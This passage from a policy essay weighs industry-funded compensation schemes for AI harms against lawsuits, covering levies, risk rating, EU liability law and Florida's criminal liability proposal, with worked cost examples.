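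The cost of climate damage is fairly simple to divide because a tonne of carbon dioxide warms the planet equally whoever emits it, so a company with 2% of the emissions can pay 2% of the bill. AI has no equivalent measure. Frazier argues that dividing the cost may be easier than it seems because Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI accounted for 45 of the main models and some had over 100 million monthly users. But these figures may not show who causes the most harm, since a popular model may be well protected against misuse and hackers may prefer an obscure one.

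Frazier expected companies to challenge the Vermont law in court. Within months, in December 2024, the US Chamber of Commerce and the American Petroleum Institute sued Vermont. Twenty-two states sued New York in February 2025, and the federal government sued both states that May. The challengers argued that federal law governs pollution that crosses state lines, and that the states were punishing companies for conduct that had been legal.

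Each side can cite earlier rulings. In 2021 the federal appeals court that covers both states threw out New York City's own climate suit against oil companies, holding that federal law barred it. On charges for past conduct, the Supreme Court ruled in 1976 that Congress could make coal companies pay black lung benefits to miners who had left the industry before the law existed. In 1998 it struck down a requirement that a company that had left coal mining in the 1960s help pay for retired miners' health care, although the five justices in the majority disagreed on the reason.

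A state AI superfund would face less risk of federal preemption than a climate superfund, because Congress has legislated far less on AI than on air pollution. The retroactivity argument would apply to a charge for models already released but not to a levy on future sales, which is one reason to prefer the levy.

| Proposal | Who pays | What triggers payment | Harm covered | Effect on lawsuits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
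| Pearl, 2018 | Buyers and sellers of self-driving cars | A crash | Injury and death | End if the victim accepts an award |
| Erdélyi and Erdélyi, 2020 | AI companies, according to risk | Unforeseeable harm, or a suit too costly or complex | Not fixed; probably only substantial losses | End if the victim accepts an award |
| European design, 2024 | Providers or distributors of high-risk systems | Injury by such a system, defective or not | Physical and mental injury, death | Continue for other losses; the fund may sue the company |
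| Frazier, 2024 | Leading developers and large adopters | Public spending on damage from AI | Cyberattacks, unemployment | Not specified; the money goes to the state |
| Haykel, 2025 | AI industry | A loss in a listed category | Unauthorised payments, business disruption and others | Could continue for severe harm, or so that the fund can recover its money |

### Who stands behind the fund

A government that guarantees a fund must cover whatever the industry's contributions do not. Tran objects that this makes the public pay for losses while the companies keep the profits. Companies might then take more risks, and governments might compete to offer them the weakest rules. Tran accepts no-fault payment, which suits harms whose cause is hard to prove. The objection to a public guarantee is weaker where the government contributes to the risk, for example by deploying a system itself.

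None of the designs in the table depends on taxpayers, and the Erdélyis rule out taxpayers as contributors. But without a rule on who covers a shortfall, the government would still face demands to rescue a fund that ran out of money.

### Where Europe stands

EU law already requires every member state to have a body that pays people hit by an uninsured or unidentified car. Insurers finance the German one in proportion to the vehicles they cover. In 2019 an expert group advising the European Commission proposed that AI compensation funds similarly pay victims who had a valid claim but nobody to collect from. It also suggested considering no-fault payments to victims of serious cybercrime. In 2020 the European Parliament called for compulsory insurance for high-risk AI, with liability of up to €2 million for a death or injury. It opposed an EU fund financed with public money, but said countries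 could set up temporary funds for disasters in which the damage exceeded the liability limits.

The Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 instead. It would have let courts order AI providers to hand over evidence and, under certain conditions, presume that a provider's fault had caused the harm. The Commission dropped the proposal because it thought governments were unlikely to agree, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive*. Poland, which held the Council presidency in the first half of 2025, had wanted to keep working on it, according to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*. The withdrawal became official on 6 October 2025, according to EAPIL's *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability* (2025).

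Its companion, a revised Product Liability Directive, did become law in October 2024, as Maastricht University's *The Withdrawal of the AI Liability Directive* notes. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law, and it applies to products that reach the market after that date. It treats software as a product and covers medically recognised psychological harm. Courts can order companies to disclose evidence, and can presume that a product was defective or that the defect caused the harm when technical complexity makes proof too difficult. Victims whose injuries are slow to appear have up to 25 years to claim, instead of the usual 10.

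The directive does not cover discrimination, invasion of privacy or purely financial loss, so a rejected job applicant or a fraud victim must rely on other law. It lets governments set up compensation schemes for particular sectors when no company is liable or the liable company is insolvent, preferably without public revenue. A European country could therefore use a levy to pay people injured by defective AI products in those cases without new EU legislation.

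### What a victim gives up

Existing compensation funds differ in whether they let victims sue. Since 1974 New Zealand has paid for accidental injuries from levies and taxes, and in return injured people cannot sue for compensation. The September 11th Victim Compensation Fund, which Congress created partly to protect the airlines, let families choose between an award and a lawsuit. Claimants under the US vaccine programme must apply to it first, but may reject its decision and sue the manufacturer. The Supreme Court narrowed that right in 2011 when it held that the law bars claims over a vaccine's design. Haykel also points to no-fault car insurance, which in some states allows lawsuits for severe injuries, and to the federal oil spill fund, which pays victims when the polluter will not and then tries to recover the money from the polluter.

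When victims can choose between a fund and a lawsuit, those with the strongest cases have the most reason to sue. Suppose a fund offers $200,000 to each of two families with $1 million claims, whose lawyers would keep a third of any award. A family with a 20% chance of winning can expect about $133,000 from a lawsuit, so it should take the fund's offer. A family with an 80% chance can expect about $533,000, so it should sue. The company would then still face the suits with the best evidence against it.

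That works only if families can judge their chances before they sign, and families who need money quickly may not wait to find out. After the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, BP's compensation facility offered individuals $5,000 and businesses $25,000 for a quick final settlement, in return for giving up the right to sue. When harm is slow to appear, people might sign before they know how ill they will become. An AI fund could allow a later claim if the illness got worse, or delay the release until the family had seen the chat logs.

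### How a flat levy rewards the careless company

Lawsuits also give companies a reason to prevent harm. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, law professor Weil argues that developers of the most advanced AI should pay for the harm they cause even if they took reasonable care, as people who blast with dynamite or keep tigers already do. Weil thinks ordinary negligence law requires too little of developers. A court would ask whether a developer had followed standard safety practices, which may not be good enough, but probably not whether it should have released the model at all.

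A fund can weaken this incentive. Suppose two companies each sell $1 billion of chatbot services a year, and each company's product does $30 million of harm without extra safeguards. Safeguards costing $12 million would cut that to $10 million, so they are worth buying. The careful company buys them and the careless one does not.

| Who pays for the harm | Cost to the careful company | Cost to the careless company |
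|---|---|---|
| Each company pays for its own | $12 million + $10 million = $22 million | $30 million |
| A flat levy on revenue covers all $40 million | $12 million + $20 million = $32 million | $20 million |

Under the levy, the careful company goes from paying $8 million less than its rival to paying $12 million more. It can now save money by dropping its safeguards. Total harm would rise to $60 million and its levy to $30 million, but that is still less than the $32 million it pays for the safeguards and levy together. Both companies would then be careless and pay $30 million each, compared with $22 million each if both bought the safeguards. If the legislature had instead fixed the levy at 2% of revenue regardless of harm, the safeguards would not reduce the levy at all.

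The careful company would leave the fund if it could, since it pays $20 million for $10 million of harm. Haykel warns that voluntary schemes could be left with the companies that have the worst safety records. Pearl's plan has this weakness because carmakers could choose whether to join.

### What risk rating repairs

Risk rating charges each company according to the harm it causes or is expected to cause. With perfect information, it would restore the first row of the table, and victims would still be paid by the fund without having to sue. In practice, a fund would probably mix a company's own record with the industry average. If *w* is the weight on its own record and there are *N* companies of equal size, a company that reduces its harm by *S* lowers its levy by:

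S × (w + (1 − w) ÷ N)

Suppose there are ten companies and half of each one's levy depends on its own record. A company that prevents $20 million of harm saves $11 million in levy, less than the $12 million the safeguards cost, so it does not buy them. It would buy them only if at least 56% of its levy depended on its own record.

Evidence from workplaces suggests that such incentives can work without lawsuits. American workers' compensation is a no-fault scheme, and large employers' premiums depend heavily on their own claims. In 1989 Viscusi and another economist, Michael Moore, estimated that workplace deaths would be more than a fifth higher without it. Evidence is mixed on no-fault car insurance, where premiums depend less on how carefully people drive. One 2001 study linked it to more fatal accidents, and another that year found no effect.

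An AI company's claims record is informative only if the fund can tell which company's product caused each harm, which it often could not do for fraud or for harms involving several chatbots. Severe harms are also rare. Suppose one company's chatbot causes one severe injury a year on average, and a rival of the same size causes one every two years. In any given year, the more dangerous company has a 37% chance of having no claims, and the safer one has a 39% chance of having at least one. It would take many years of claims to tell them apart, and by then both companies would have replaced their models several times.

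Deposit insurers inspect banks to judge their risk before they fail. Until 1993 all American banks paid the same rate for deposit insurance, however risky they were. Since then the rate has depended on how much capital a bank holds and on its supervisors' ratings, though from 1996 to 2006 more than 90% of banks paid nothing because the fund had reached its target size. An AI fund could similarly base its levies on safety tests, the number of users and how they use the product. But bank examiners know from past failures that low capital is dangerous, while nobody yet knows how well a chatbot's score on a safety test predicts injuries. Haykel suggests a federal incident reporting programme to start collecting this data.

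### The case for replacing lawsuits

Compensation funds can pay faster than lawsuits. The September 11th fund finished making its awards in 2004, less than three years after the attacks, and about 97% of the families of those killed took part. The last wrongful death suit against an airline over the attacks ended in 2011.

No-fault schemes can spend less on lawyers than lawsuits do. The research organisation RAND found that victims in American asbestos lawsuits received about 42 cents of every dollar spent, and the rest went to lawyers and other legal costs. But a later RAND study found that no-fault car insurance had become more expensive than fault-based insurance, mainly because its medical costs had grown faster.

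A levy gives developers more certainty because it is easier to budget for than an unpredictable jury award. The Erdélyis argue that uncertainty about liability discourages useful innovation. But developers gain this certainty only if the fund comes with a release from lawsuits. If it only fills gaps, companies pay the levy and can still lose in court.

The argument for a fund is strongest where no lawsuit could succeed. Weil, who calls liability the best tool for most AI policy problems, accepts that nobody could sue over election interference, misinformation, or harm that results from a long chain of causes. A fund would not reduce deterrence in these cases, because lawsuits provide none. But it could pay only identifiable victims, so it would help a woman whose fake nude came from an unknown app much more than it would help voters misled by a false story.

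### Evidence that only lawsuits bring out

The tobacco litigation made the industry's internal documents public. A no-fault fund would not need such documents, because claims would not depend on what a company knew. In a chatbot case, the family may already have a transcript of the conversation, but only the company has records of its safety tests, its employees' warnings and its decision to release the model. The Erdélyis acknowledge that compensation funds are less public and transparent than trials, and that this may matter a great deal to victims.

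Openness mattered to the family of Mark Bavis, a passenger on one of the hijacked planes. They refused the September 11th fund and spent years gathering evidence about airport security before they settled the last of the wrongful death suits. But lawsuits do not guarantee openness either. The Character.AI cases were settled before the evidence could be examined publicly at trial.

A law can require disclosure as a condition of protection from lawsuits. Pearl would have carmakers share data as a condition of taking part. Haykel suggests that companies could receive immunity only if they accepted outside audits and joined a compensation fund. Such rules produce only the information their drafters thought to ask for, whereas a lawyer who finds a worrying email during a lawsuit can demand more documents. Keeping lawsuits available for the most serious cases would preserve some of this ability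 to follow up.

### A price for doing harm

Faivre and Cen's worry that a price on harm can look like permission has some experimental support. The economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini had day-care centres in Israel fine parents who collected their children late. The number of late parents roughly doubled, and it stayed high after the fine ended. The study involved parents rather than companies, and the fine was small, but the result suggests that a low price can be worse than none if it replaces a sense of obligation. A legislature could reduce the risk by stating that paying the levy is no defence in court, and by leaving regulators free to order changes to a product or ban it.

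A release could also make it harder for courts to use small accidents to deter disasters. Weil wants courts to award punitive damages, which go beyond the victim's loss, when a small accident reveals the risk of a disaster too large for any company or insurer to pay for. On that reasoning, damages for the Hugging Face break-in should reflect what a similar attack on a power grid might do. If 1,000 such near misses occur for every disaster, damages could deter disasters up to 1,000 times the largest insurable loss, but if only ten occur, the limit falls to ten times that loss. A fund that paid the victims of each near miss in return for a release would leave courts with few chances to award such damages. For the same reason, Weil thinks that capping liability, as the US does for nuclear accidents, makes sense only if the aim is to compensate victims rather than prevent catastrophes.

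Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, wants to use criminal punishment instead. In September 2026 he proposed a law under which companies that own, control or distribute an AI product involved in a crime could face fines, payments to victims, court-ordered monitoring and suspension of their business in the state, according to CBS News' *Florida proposes fines, monitorship, and state suspension for AI companies*. His office did not publish the full text or say what prosecutors would have to prove about a company's knowledge or intent, The Capitolist's *Uthmeier Pushes Legislation on Corporate Liability for AI-Assisted Crimes* (2026) reported. Legislators will not consider the proposal before March 2027 unless the governor or legislative leaders call a special session.

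The proposal creates no fund. The convicted company would pay its own victims, so a careful competitor would not share the cost. But victims would receive nothing unless prosecutors brought a case and proved it beyond reasonable doubt, a much higher standard than in a civil suit. Victims who were paid could probably still sue. Under Florida's existing restitution law, a court deducts such payments from any later civil award, and a convicted defendant cannot deny the essential facts of the crime in the civil case.
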